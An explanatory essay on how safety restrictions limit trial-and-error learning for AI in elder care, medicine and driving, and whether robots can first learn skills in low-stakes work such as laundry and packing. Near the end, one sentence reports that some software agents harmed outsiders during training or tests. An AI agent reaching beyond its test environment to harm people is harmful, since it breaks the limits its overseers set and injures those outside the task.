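# How the need for safety limits trial-and-error learning in AI, and whether skill can be learned first where mistakes are cheap

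## Why trial and error is restricted where mistakes injure people

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. In elder care, medicine and driving, a bad action can injure somebody, so developers, hospitals and regulators allow few trials, which leaves the system little to learn from. It is an open question how much this slows progress in those fields and whether a system can learn most of the skill somewhere safer.

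A robot that helps an old woman stand up from a bed has to slide its arms under her armpits, wait for her to lean forward, lift at a pace her legs can follow and let go only when she has her balance. Human carers get this slightly wrong many times while learning, but a robot that gets it wrong may drop her and break her hip.

Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, taught a two-armed robot on wheels to help a person rise from a chair. Nearly all of its training data, 957 demonstrations, came from a simulator with a simulated person. When the team tested the robot on a manikin, its arms did not reliably reach the height needed for standing, so the team added five demonstrations with a real person, totaling six minutes and 26 seconds. The final trial had one able-bodied volunteer, with the robot running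 at reduced speed and an operator with an emergency stop. The team left trials with people who have trouble standing to future work.

### Demonstrations, attempts and exploration

Such a robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) writes π(a|s) for the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. In practice the policy is usually a neural network. For the standing-up robot, the inputs are a three-dimensional outline of the person and the robot's own joint positions, and the outputs are small changes to those joint positions.

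Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations. A person or a script performs the task while a recorder stores the sensor readings and the actions that followed, and training adjusts the network until it produces the same actions in the same situations. The learner does nothing risky while it learns, which is a great advantage, but the data cover only the situations a competent demonstrator gets into. If the robot's arm is five centimetres lower than any demonstrator held it, the data offer little guidance.

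*I3L* (2026), a study of robots that move about and handle objects, compared two ways of using 100 extra training runs across eight tasks. Adding 100 expert demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 32.7 percentage points. Adding 100 corrections, in which a person stepped in during the robot's own attempt, raised it by an average of 68.3 points. Corrections probably helped more because they cover situations where the robot's own policy goes wrong, which expert demonstrations rarely include.

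In reinforcement learning, a robot learns entirely from its own attempts. Each action earns a numerical reward, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as the sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The designer needs to know how to score the task, but not how to do it. However, the robot must explore, trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them.

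Exploration is necessary because an untried action yields no data about its result. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) illustrates this with a doctor who sees whether the treatment she prescribed worked, but not what the other treatment would have done. The textbook also has a two-option example that applies to a choice between treatments with its numbers unchanged.

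Suppose the robot can lift the woman in two ways. With method A, it bears nearly all her weight. This always works, but her legs do little, so the reward is always 1/2. With method B, it waits for her to lean forward and lifts along with her. Three times in four she stands well, for a reward of 1. Otherwise she sinks back onto the mattress, for a reward of 0. B is the better method because its average reward is 3/4. The robot tries each method once, then uses whichever has the higher average reward so far.

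The single try of B fails with probability 1/4. B's average is then 0, against 1/2 for A, so the robot chooses A and never uses B again, which leaves it no way to correct the estimate. Over the next 1,000 lifts, it earns about 250 fewer units of reward than it would have with B. Bad luck slightly later has the same effect. If B succeeds once and then fails twice, its average drops to 1/3 and the robot abandons it. If B wins ties, the total probability that the robot settles on A permanently is one in three. An even more cautious robot, which refuses any method without a record of success, never tries B and so always settles on A.

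Psychologists and economists know this pattern from people and firms, and Denrell and March (2001) called it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that returns to options that look good and avoids those that look bad will discover its overestimates but keep its underestimates. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the argument to learners that still choose options that look bad, but less often.

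Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) proved in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that the failure in the example above is typical. They modelled a succession of self-interested users who each make a few choices between two options and pass on their results. In every instance of the problem, there is some chance that users almost stop choosing the better option, and the expected loss grows in proportion to time. This remains true when users care only about the worst result in their short series, as a driver using an autopilot might because a single crash matters so much. The paper also reports an exception from earlier work. If cases differ enough from one another, and the result in one case is informative about the next, the variety of cases provides enough exploration that a learner that never experiments can come close to the best possible performance. A hospital whose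 patients vary widely may therefore lose less by being cautious than the bedside example suggests.

Where failures do little harm, the easy remedy is to choose options at random in a small share of attempts. But if method B fails by dropping the woman on the floor, that remedy means deliberately using a method on her that looks worse on the evidence so far.

### What makes a domain high-stakes

Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, counts driving, robotics, healthcare and recommender systems as high-stakes domains, though a poor film suggestion does far less harm than a collision. Four features distinguish the cases better: how bad a single mistake can be, whether it can be undone, whether it falls on people who never agreed to take part, and whether the result arrives promptly and in a form that anyone can interpret. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems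 in AI Safety*, illustrated irreversibility by observing that a bad move in a video game loses some points, while in the real world it can destroy the machine or leave it in a state it cannot get out of.

| Domain | Severity of one mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Exposure without agreement | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder care | Falls, fractures | Often not, in a frail body | Some clients cannot give informed consent | A fall shows at once; pain, fear or lost strength may show weeks later |
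| Medicine | Disability, death | Often not | Most patients can consent; an unconscious one cannot | Often late, and the patient might have changed anyway |
| Driving | Injury, death | No | Pedestrians and other drivers | Immediate for a crash, ambiguous for a near miss |
| Writing software | Usually a failed test | Usually, by restoring the last version | Few people before release | Seconds |
| Dishwashing | A broken plate | Buy another | Hardly anyone | Immediate and visible |

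The biggest problem in driving is consent, because pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk, and in medicine it is feedback. Elder care has serious problems with all four. The two contrast cases are not safe everywhere, because the stakes depend on the setting as well as the skill. A software error can harm a patient if the program controls an infusion pump, and a robot arm that is harmless over an empty sink can injure an elderly person standing next to it.

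### Three losses

Caution takes three separate things from a learning system, and a remedy for one may leave the others as they were.

The clearest effect of this restriction is the small number of trials. Ban and colleagues had five real demonstrations. In *Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (2025), a humanoid robot learned to reposition and wipe a person in bed from 18 trials, nine for each task, using a mannequin 1.8 metres tall that weighed eight kilograms. A human operator controlled the robot remotely in every trial. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a standard game-playing system makes on the order of a million fatal mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff.

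Safety explains only part of the shortage of robot data. The roboticist Brendan Tidd, in an article by Radcliffe and Green (2026) for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, points out that one minute of robot data takes one minute to collect, whatever the robot is doing. Robots also wear out. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026), built for reinforcement learning research, wore holes in its feet as it learned. A dishwashing robot also collects data in real time and wears out with use.

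Safety limits also make trials less varied, and the missing ones are those near the point where things go wrong. The robot tests in *HazardArena* (2026) show this clearly because they had plenty of trials, 100 for each combination of model, training condition and instruction. Some instructions were dangerous, such as putting a utensil into a power strip, so the experimenters disconnected the strip from the mains. They also used an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. These sensible precautions meant that no trial could show how a real shock or burn begins.

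The standing-up robot's training data have the same gap. Ban and colleagues kept only successful runs, and they suspect that the lack of recovery examples explains some of the failures in simulation, where the robot placed its arms badly and did not correct itself. Data of this kind contain little information about where the safe region ends, so the designer has to guess and leave a wide margin.

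Trial and error can also let a system revise its behaviour quickly. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote control programs for household robots, ran them and rewrote them based on the results. After one robot turned on the spot and hit a cabinet with its rear, the model checked the area the base would sweep before every move. In a simulated toast-making task, four copies of the model working in parallel in four simulated kitchens produced a program that scored 92.2 per cent after 4.9 hours. A single copy made 50 per cent more attempts and took 13.7 hours to reach 63.3 per cent.

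If the mistake had involved an old man with a walking frame instead of the cabinet, the next attempt would have had to wait for an investigation, new tests on a mannequin and perhaps an ethics committee's review. Four attempts also couldn't run in parallel with the same man. Late feedback slows learning too, even without a serious injury. If a bad lift shows up as a sore shoulder a week later, each revision takes at least a week.

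### Early work on safe exploration

Researchers had worked on parts of this problem for decades before García and Fernández reviewed the work in 2015. They defined safe reinforcement learning as the search for policies with high expected return in problems where the system must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints while it learns, after release, or both. They complained that most exploration methods were "blind to the risk of actions".

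They sorted the remedies into those that change what the system maximises and those that change how it explores. In an example of the first kind, taken from Matthias Heger's 1994 work, one policy has an average return of 311 and a worst case of 44, while another always returns 310 (both figures omit a small term common to the two policies). Ordinary reinforcement learning selects the first policy because its average is one point higher, while a worst-case criterion selects the second. A worst-case criterion can also make a system too cautious. In a later test on a simulated walk along a cliff, worst-case learning proved extremely pessimistic, like the cautious robot in the bedside example. With the second kind of remedy, the learner may start from a teacher's examples, ask a teacher for help when unsure, or use a measure of risk to decide which actions to try.

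A year later, Amodei and colleagues included "safe exploration" in a list of practical research problems for AI safety. They noted that engineers mostly relied on hard-coded rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that they would work for a system running a power grid.

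Their suggestions included demonstrations, simulators, free exploration inside a region where even the worst mistake is recoverable, and human checks on risky actions. They thought human checks could be difficult because a learner may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for people to review. They also thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

A system that collects its own data must act while only partly trained. To address this, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), derived an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every round of training and analysed how safety trades off against improvement of the policy. Kushwaha and colleagues report that by 2026 the most common formulation was to maximise reward while keeping expected harm within stated limits.

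### Four views

People now hold four views about the shortage of trials, and a person can hold more than one. The first is that caution itself slows learning in high-stakes work, so these fields will trail others as long as trials stay scarce. The second is that systems should learn general skills in low-stakes work, where mistakes do little harm, before applying them to dangerous work. The third is that simulators and recorded data can replace most real trials. The fourth is that systems can learn on the job, among the people they serve, provided that a safety limit caps the harm or risk they may cause.

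## The view that caution slows learning in high-stakes work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes hurt people.

### Learning through use

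Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods (such as large language models), the products companies build with them, and adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product). Methods can improve in months while use hardly changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by claiming that adoption in safety-critical areas is slow. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques with few inputs. They think safety is a major reason, because testers can't foresee every situation a complex model will face. Their example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether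 a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a tool meant to warn physicians early.

Products improve through use. A self-driving car that drives better can go out in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the next version. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar cycle of improvement in a few hours. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the need for safety, because it limited how far each round could expand on the one before.

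Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 miles of driving per round and needs to reach a billion, a millionfold increase. That takes six steps if each round can be ten times as large as the last, but 20 if the public and regulators will tolerate only a doubling. At a year per step, the same learning method needs 20 years instead of six.

Slow adoption therefore holds back the products themselves. Narayanan wrote in slides of the same title for a World Bank conference that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", because, he argued, AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. The essay adds that much of what organisations know is unwritten and that privacy rules restrict what they can share, so each sector, and sometimes each organisation, may have to go through the loop separately. For example, a care home's way of getting a particular resident out of bed is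 probably not written down.

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025) is a reading of the essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor checked it in draft. It gives a good example of something people could learn only through use. Self-driving cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Testers would probably not have thought to plan for this.

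### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. He now describes what followed as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and each further nine takes as much work as the one before. By his loose count, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, and he says more remain.

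If each tenfold cut in a robot's failure rate takes the same amount of work, c, then reaching a failure rate of p takes c × log₁₀(1/p). A dishwashing robot that may break one plate in 100 needs 2c of work. A lifting robot that may drop one person in a million lifts needs 6c, which is three times as much.

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, estimated the reliability that driving demands. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in 10 billion decisions. A very good text-generation model from the laboratory Redwood Research reached 99.997 per cent reliability, or one failure in about 33,000, which is about five orders of magnitude worse. She made a similar estimate for surgery. Cosmetic operations kill about one in 300,000 healthy patients, so if each operation includes 200 chances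 to kill the patient, surgeons make a fatal mistake in at most one of every 60 million such chances.

Vance blames the gap partly on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, because they reward average performance. One popular test of handwriting recognition has 10,000 images. A model that errs once in 1,000 images will score about 99.9 per cent. Models that err once in a million images and once in a billion will both usually get a perfect score. Researchers who work to raise the score therefore have little reason to pursue the reliability that driving needs.

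Readers of her post objected that few of a driver's 100 decisions per mile are matters of life and death, since a driver can usually correct a bad one with the next. They also gave some credit to the engineers who design forgiving roads and vehicles. Both points are fair, and they reduce how reliable the driving policy itself has to be. But they don't change the death rate per mile, which is the figure the public will compare.

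Vance also worked on AI for the McDonald's drive-through, where the main danger was an offensive remark. The language model wasn't allowed to generate any text, and people approved every line of dialogue in advance. This made the system about as safe as one that talks can be, but it also kept the system from exploring new responses.

Karpathy and Vance show that driving has further to go than most work, but they don't show that systems learn it more slowly. Even if the dishwasher and the car gained nines of reliability at the same pace, the dishwasher would be ready years earlier. The first view also needs evidence that each nine takes longer to gain where trials are restricted.

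### Comparing the pace across fields

In July 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a rough comparison of AI systems' 50 per cent time horizons in different fields. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long human professionals need for the task. METR worked out the horizons from published scores on existing benchmarks in fields such as software, mathematics, science questions and computer use.

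Driving has no such benchmark, so METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. A disengagement occurs when the automatic system stops driving, for example because a human takes over. The data on Tesla's system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with readings from two tracking apps. METR dropped software versions with few recorded miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance to time at 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

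It then multiplied the average time between disengagements by the natural logarithm of 2. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment and average k minutes apart, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half at t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages an hour between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

The same formula supports Vance's point about averages, since that car would get through only about 36 seconds with 99 per cent reliability. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons even for software. It explains in the notes to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

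Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates. So AI can improve quickly in a field where it still performs badly.

Karpathy's count gives a somewhat higher figure. Each nine of reliability makes failures ten times rarer, which is about 3.3 doublings. Two or three nines in five years is therefore 1.3 to 2 doublings a year, and the top of that range barely reaches the slowest pace in software and reasoning. Karpathy's count was a guess and METR's figure depends on owners' reports, but both estimates show slower improvement in driving than in software and reasoning.

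It is less clear how much this supports the first view. METR warns that owners might use the system only in conditions they know it can handle, and that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. Drivers may also take over because they are nervous, even when nothing is about to go wrong. And driving is the only real-world activity in the comparison. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning. This fits the first view, which predicts quick progress where trials are cheap. But METR compared test scores with performance on public roads, which may be harder to master for reasons unrelated to caution.

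METR's tracker, last updated on 8 May 2026 according to a copy from that August, covers language models on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. For other fields, METR refers readers to the 2025 comparison. By May 2026, METR was warning that software measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short, while its driving figure still dated from July 2025.

### Other explanations for Tesla's pace

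Tesla is a poor example of a company with too few trials. By March 2026 it had about 1.1 million customers for its driver-assistance system, and every trip they take with it is a real-world trial in which a human can take over. If the number of trials alone determined how fast a company learns, Tesla should be one of the fastest learners in any physical field.

A defender of the first view can answer that these trials are the wrong kind. Drivers take over before a mistake plays out, so Tesla often can't tell what would have happened, and it can't let cars try strange manoeuvres in traffic. The fleet makes up for the small number of trials, but not for the lack of variety in situations close to failure. This argument is plausible, but it is narrower than the claim METR's figures seem to support, and it implies that many more miles of the same kind would help only a little.

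Weak perception may explain the slow progress of self-driving cars as much as caution does. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the time went into giving cars reliable vision and enough common sense to respond to a person waving traffic down the road, and that general models now provide both. Moving AI into a new field would then be like taking a finished self-driving car to another city, which is hard but wouldn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much general models really provide without further work, because they still make mistakes and have gaps. He agreed that anything purely digital is far easier to change than anything that touches the physical world.

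A car's computer also has to react at once, which limits the size of the model it can run. A program that writes software can take longer to respond. Patel guessed that the model in a car has tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), very few compared with language models, and Karpathy broadly accepted the point about speed.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies, and the comparison makes their view that caution slows learning harder to defend. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor use these histories to argue that safety is good for business, but if caution slows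 learning, it is surprising that the most cautious of the four did so well.

One possible explanation is that a serious accident can end a company's trials, so a developer that takes fewer risks each month may collect more experience over ten years. Comparing four companies with different sensors, budgets and strategies can't settle the question. A better test would hold the restrictions constant and change something else. If Tesla started improving much faster after adopting a stronger vision model, with the same drivers under the same rules, that would suggest that perception had been limiting its progress.

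Scott Alexander disputed the idea of an inherent limit on how fast AI can learn in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from a group that expects AI to advance very fast. He wrote that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours, so nothing about roads forces learning to take decades. Today's systems need far too much data, but he sees no reason why later ones should.

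If a system needs N real trials and society allows r of them a year, learning takes N/r years. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why r is small and grows slowly, while Alexander argues that N can shrink. If N falls by nine tenths, learning that would have taken 20 years takes two under the same safety rules.

The teenager is a weaker example than she seems, because she has spent 16 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do, mostly in places where mistakes did little harm. She is better evidence for the second view, that general skill should come first. "Passable" driving is also far less safe than one death per 100 million miles. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer the objection too. They doubt that any single breakthrough will let AI learn from little data in every setting, and note that language models can already learn from a few examples, but only for a limited set of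 tasks. Alexander's objection refutes the idea of a permanent limit on how fast AI can learn, but not the claim that restricted trials slow current systems, which need a lot of data.

### Slow learning and slow permission

An outside observer can't tell whether a useful machine is late because it learns slowly or because people won't let it work even though it is good enough.

Radiology may be a case of the second kind. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasts show the profession growing for decades, and that the growth doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability in which radiologists beat AI. If he is right, more trials would do little to make AI replace radiologists sooner.

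Much of the other evidence is also about permission. The 50 or so prediction tools show that institutions prefer old methods, but not that the new methods learned slowly. In October 2025 Semafor attributed the slow commercial rollout of Google's cars to the company's understanding of the risk, which is a reason to delay release. Karpathy thinks Waymo runs few cars because they aren't yet economical, and he expects law and insurance to matter as well. Only the history of self-driving directly supports the claim that slow adoption slows improvement, and weak perception and small computers could also explain the slow improvement in that case.

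*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, but objects that this is evidence about institutions, not about the technology. The objection weakens the learning argument less than it seems to, because Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions affect the technology. When a hospital refuses to use a system, the system doesn't get the experience there that would improve it. How much this matters depends on how much of the skill the system can learn only in that hospital.

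Alexander thinks institutions are losing control over the use of AI anyway. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by their employers, and argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), does not answer him point by point, because they thought he had mistaken where they disagreed, but it does address the speed of adoption. They wrote that access to a tool is not the same as serious use, and that figures for doctors' use of AI often include chores such as transcribing dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

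Even if Alexander's figure is the better guide, heavy use doesn't guarantee much learning. The developer has to find out what happened to the patient, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan probably won't report the result weeks later. Elder care has a further obstacle because, unlike a doctor opening a chatbot on her phone, a carer needs permission to use a lifting robot at work.

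Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position since. They wrote in the 2025 reply that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so better technical design can't remove them. In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson accepted their account of slow economic effects but not their optimism about AI's dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan repeated that new products, changes in working practice and regulation all stand between a new capability and its economic effect. They also said that this argument doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology.

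## The view that general skill should first be learned where mistakes are cheap

Supporters of the second view accept that dangerous work will allow few real trials. They want a system to practise first on jobs such as packing boxes and folding laundry, so that it starts the dangerous work already skilled, like Alexander's teenage driver.

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this case to Patel in September 2025 in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He also co-founded Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose models for controlling robots, so he has a commercial interest in being right.

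### Levine's argument

Patel asked why household robots wouldn't take as long to develop as self-driving cars, which Google began working on in 2009. Levine first answered that perception has improved, but conceded that this only makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009 and doesn't make robotics easier than driving.

His main reason is that a robot can often recover from its mistakes in work like washing dishes, whereas a learner driver's mistakes usually do too much damage. Nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but most people would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised. Dishes can break too, but when a robot can correct a mistake and carry on, it finishes the job and also learns something that helps it avoid the mistake next time.

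Levine is right that a far larger share of the mistakes that are useful for learning are harmless at a sink than on a motorway, but the contrast is a little too sharp. Drivers correct small errors all the time, such as drifting towards the edge of a lane, and some mistakes at a sink can cause injury, such as mishandling a carving knife.

He also admitted that some handling tasks are dangerous. For those he relies partly on common sense, meaning reasonable guesses about what would happen, without having to make the mistake first. Models trained on text and images can now supply such guesses. For example, a robot that detects a sign warning of a slippery floor can query a language model about what will happen if it walks there.

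Google's RT-2, a robot model from 2023, showed how this kind of knowledge can guide a robot arm. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. She had never appeared in the robot data, but the model had learned who she was from the web, and the robot moved the can to her photograph.

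Common sense of this kind is fairly coarse, and Levine said that it doesn't amount to expert behaviour. A lifting robot can learn from a language model that an old woman may fall if her knees give way, but not how her weight will shift on its arms in the half second before that happens. The robot can therefore avoid the crudest mistakes, but still has to learn to avoid the finer ones from experience.

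The last part of the argument is that the more narrowly a company defines a robot's job, the sooner the robot can do it for real customers. It might start by making coffee and later run the coffee shop. Levine compared this to coding assistants, which at first completed single functions and later drafted most of a routine change to a program. He cares more about when robots' useful work will start producing data that improves them than about when the robots will be finished. He hoped to see useful robots within a year or two, and his median estimate for one that could run a house alone was five years.

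### The deployment-and-data cycle

Levine calls this process a flywheel. The best-documented example is π\*0.6, a vision-language-action model his company released in November 2025. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot's arms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) taught it to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

The cycle begins with training the model on demonstrations, first on tens of thousands of hours from many tasks and many kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of the particular job. Physical Intelligence's plain-language account, *π\*0.6* (2025), explains why that isn't enough. A small slip puts the robot in a situation its demonstrations didn't cover, where bigger mistakes are more likely, and the errors compound. According to the company, imitation easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time, but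 very rarely one that succeeds every time.

Next, the robot attempts the job itself, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes control when the robot makes a mistake. These takeovers show the robot how to recover from its own mistakes. Amin and colleagues think takeovers can fix large mistakes but not everything, because even experts intervene inconsistently and can't do much to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

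The robot therefore also learns from its own successes and failures, but it is hard to work out which action caused a failure. If a robot can't fit the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the ground coffee) into the machine, the mistake may have been the angle at which it picked it up.

Amin and colleagues deal with this by training a second network, called a value function, to predict how many steps remain until the job is done. Every step earns a reward of −1, a successful finish earns 0 and a failure earns a large penalty, −C. The value V of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still to go. The advantage of an action, which measures how much better things went than the value function expected, is

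A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(situation after N steps) − V(situation now).

Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to go, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot instead picks up the portafilter at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 500 over those 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 400 = −150. The negative advantage marks the grasp as a mistake long before the robot fails to fit the portafilter.

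The team then retrains the policy on all the data, good and bad, with a short text label on each action. The label is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for that task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Human corrections are always labeled positive. When the robot goes back to work, its instructions include the positive label, so it picks the kind of action that went well. The team can then repeat the process with the better policy.

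| Task | Time limit | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 attempts on four robots, no takeovers | 50 per cent more successes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt, collar always facing up | 200 seconds | 600 attempts, no takeovers | 97 per cent success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 seconds | 600 attempts alone, 360 with takeovers | Twice as many successes per hour |

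On espresso and a more varied load of laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight. Success rates were above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry.

These are large gains, but 90 per cent is only the first of Karpathy's nines, and the lifting robot needs six, or 99.9999 per cent. The company was also testing its own model. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, a 2026 outside review that mentions the coffee and box-folding videos, advises taking such demonstrations with "a large grain of salt" and says robots' abilities still seem very limited.

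The robot also explored little, even though it was free to fail. Amin and colleagues describe its exploration as largely greedy, meaning it did what already looked best and found new methods only through chance variation and human takeovers. They think this is reasonable when the starting policy is already decent. But the robot in the bedside example was greedy too, and it could settle permanently on the worse way of lifting. So far, low-stakes work has let robots make many more attempts without making those attempts much bolder.

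### Later models and wider use

In *π0.7* (April 2026), Ai, Amin and colleagues used the results of this practice to train a single general model. For π\*0.6, the team had trained a separate specialist for each task. The new model learned from the specialists' practice runs and much other data, and it matched the specialists on all their tasks without further training on any one task. It folded varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did. When the team left the robots' own runs out of the training data, performance fell on all these tasks.

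*RL Token*, by Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, reports that a few hours of practice data were enough to improve robots' performance on precise tasks such as installing screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in cables.

Other researchers have run the cycle with many robots at once. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled the experience of 16 two-armed robots across eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. One shared policy reached an average success rate of 95 per cent, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. By October, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) had extended shared learning to 96 robots. Sharing helps because a fleet meets many unusual failures that a single robot would rarely meet, and every robot can learn from them.

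That same month the company opened its models to outside developers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that the company's early partners had quite different problems, such as an inside-out garment or an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop, but followed much the same routine. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it and used the failures to decide what data to collect next. After four days of this, one partner, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly.

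### Candidate early domains

Warehouses are an obvious place to start because a badly packed order can be packed again. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes an account by Ultra, whose robots pack online orders for paying customers. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4 per cent autonomy. When the model fails, a remote worker takes over, and the intervention becomes training data for the next version.

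Laundry is even safer, since the usual failure is a crumpled shirt. In the same publication, Weave, which runs folding robots in a San Francisco laundromat, reports that adding its own data to the model's general training cut missed grasps by 42 per cent and halved the number of takeovers per load. Both companies supplied their own figures, but the results are good evidence that data from paid work can improve the robot that does it.

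Kitchens are more varied and somewhat more dangerous, since they have knives, boiling water and people reaching across one another. A robot that loads dishwashers after closing time avoids most of these hazards.

Closed industrial sites are different because mistakes there could seriously harm anyone nearby. Actor, one of Physical Intelligence's partners, runs a wheel loader in Utah with nobody inside. It scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck, and it can crush a person. Such a site is safe for learning only if people stay out, so the site's operator has to enforce that rule as strictly as any rule about the robot's behaviour.

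Trial-and-error learning in software doesn't need physical barriers, such as a fence around a machine. Tests are quick and changes are easy to undo, so a program can discard 999 bad attempts and keep the thousandth. This holds only while the system can't reach anything outside its test environment, and some software agents have harmed outsiders during training or tests.

### What the early domain must provide

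None of this helps a care home unless the early domain pays its way, shares structure with the later one and produces informative mistakes.

Somebody has to fund the practice. In Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of to get more data*, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, describes a "chicken-and-egg problem": robots need a lot of data before they can do useful work, but they can't collect data from that work until they can do it. To get started, a company called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras on the cleaners' caps and sell the recordings.

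Robots doing paid work for customers could collect a lot of data. The biggest open collection of robot demonstrations contains 3,500 hours, and sixteen robots working eight hours a day would record more than that in a month. But Levine warns that robot data are repetitive, so a robot probably learns much less from the thousandth hour of packing boxes than from the first.

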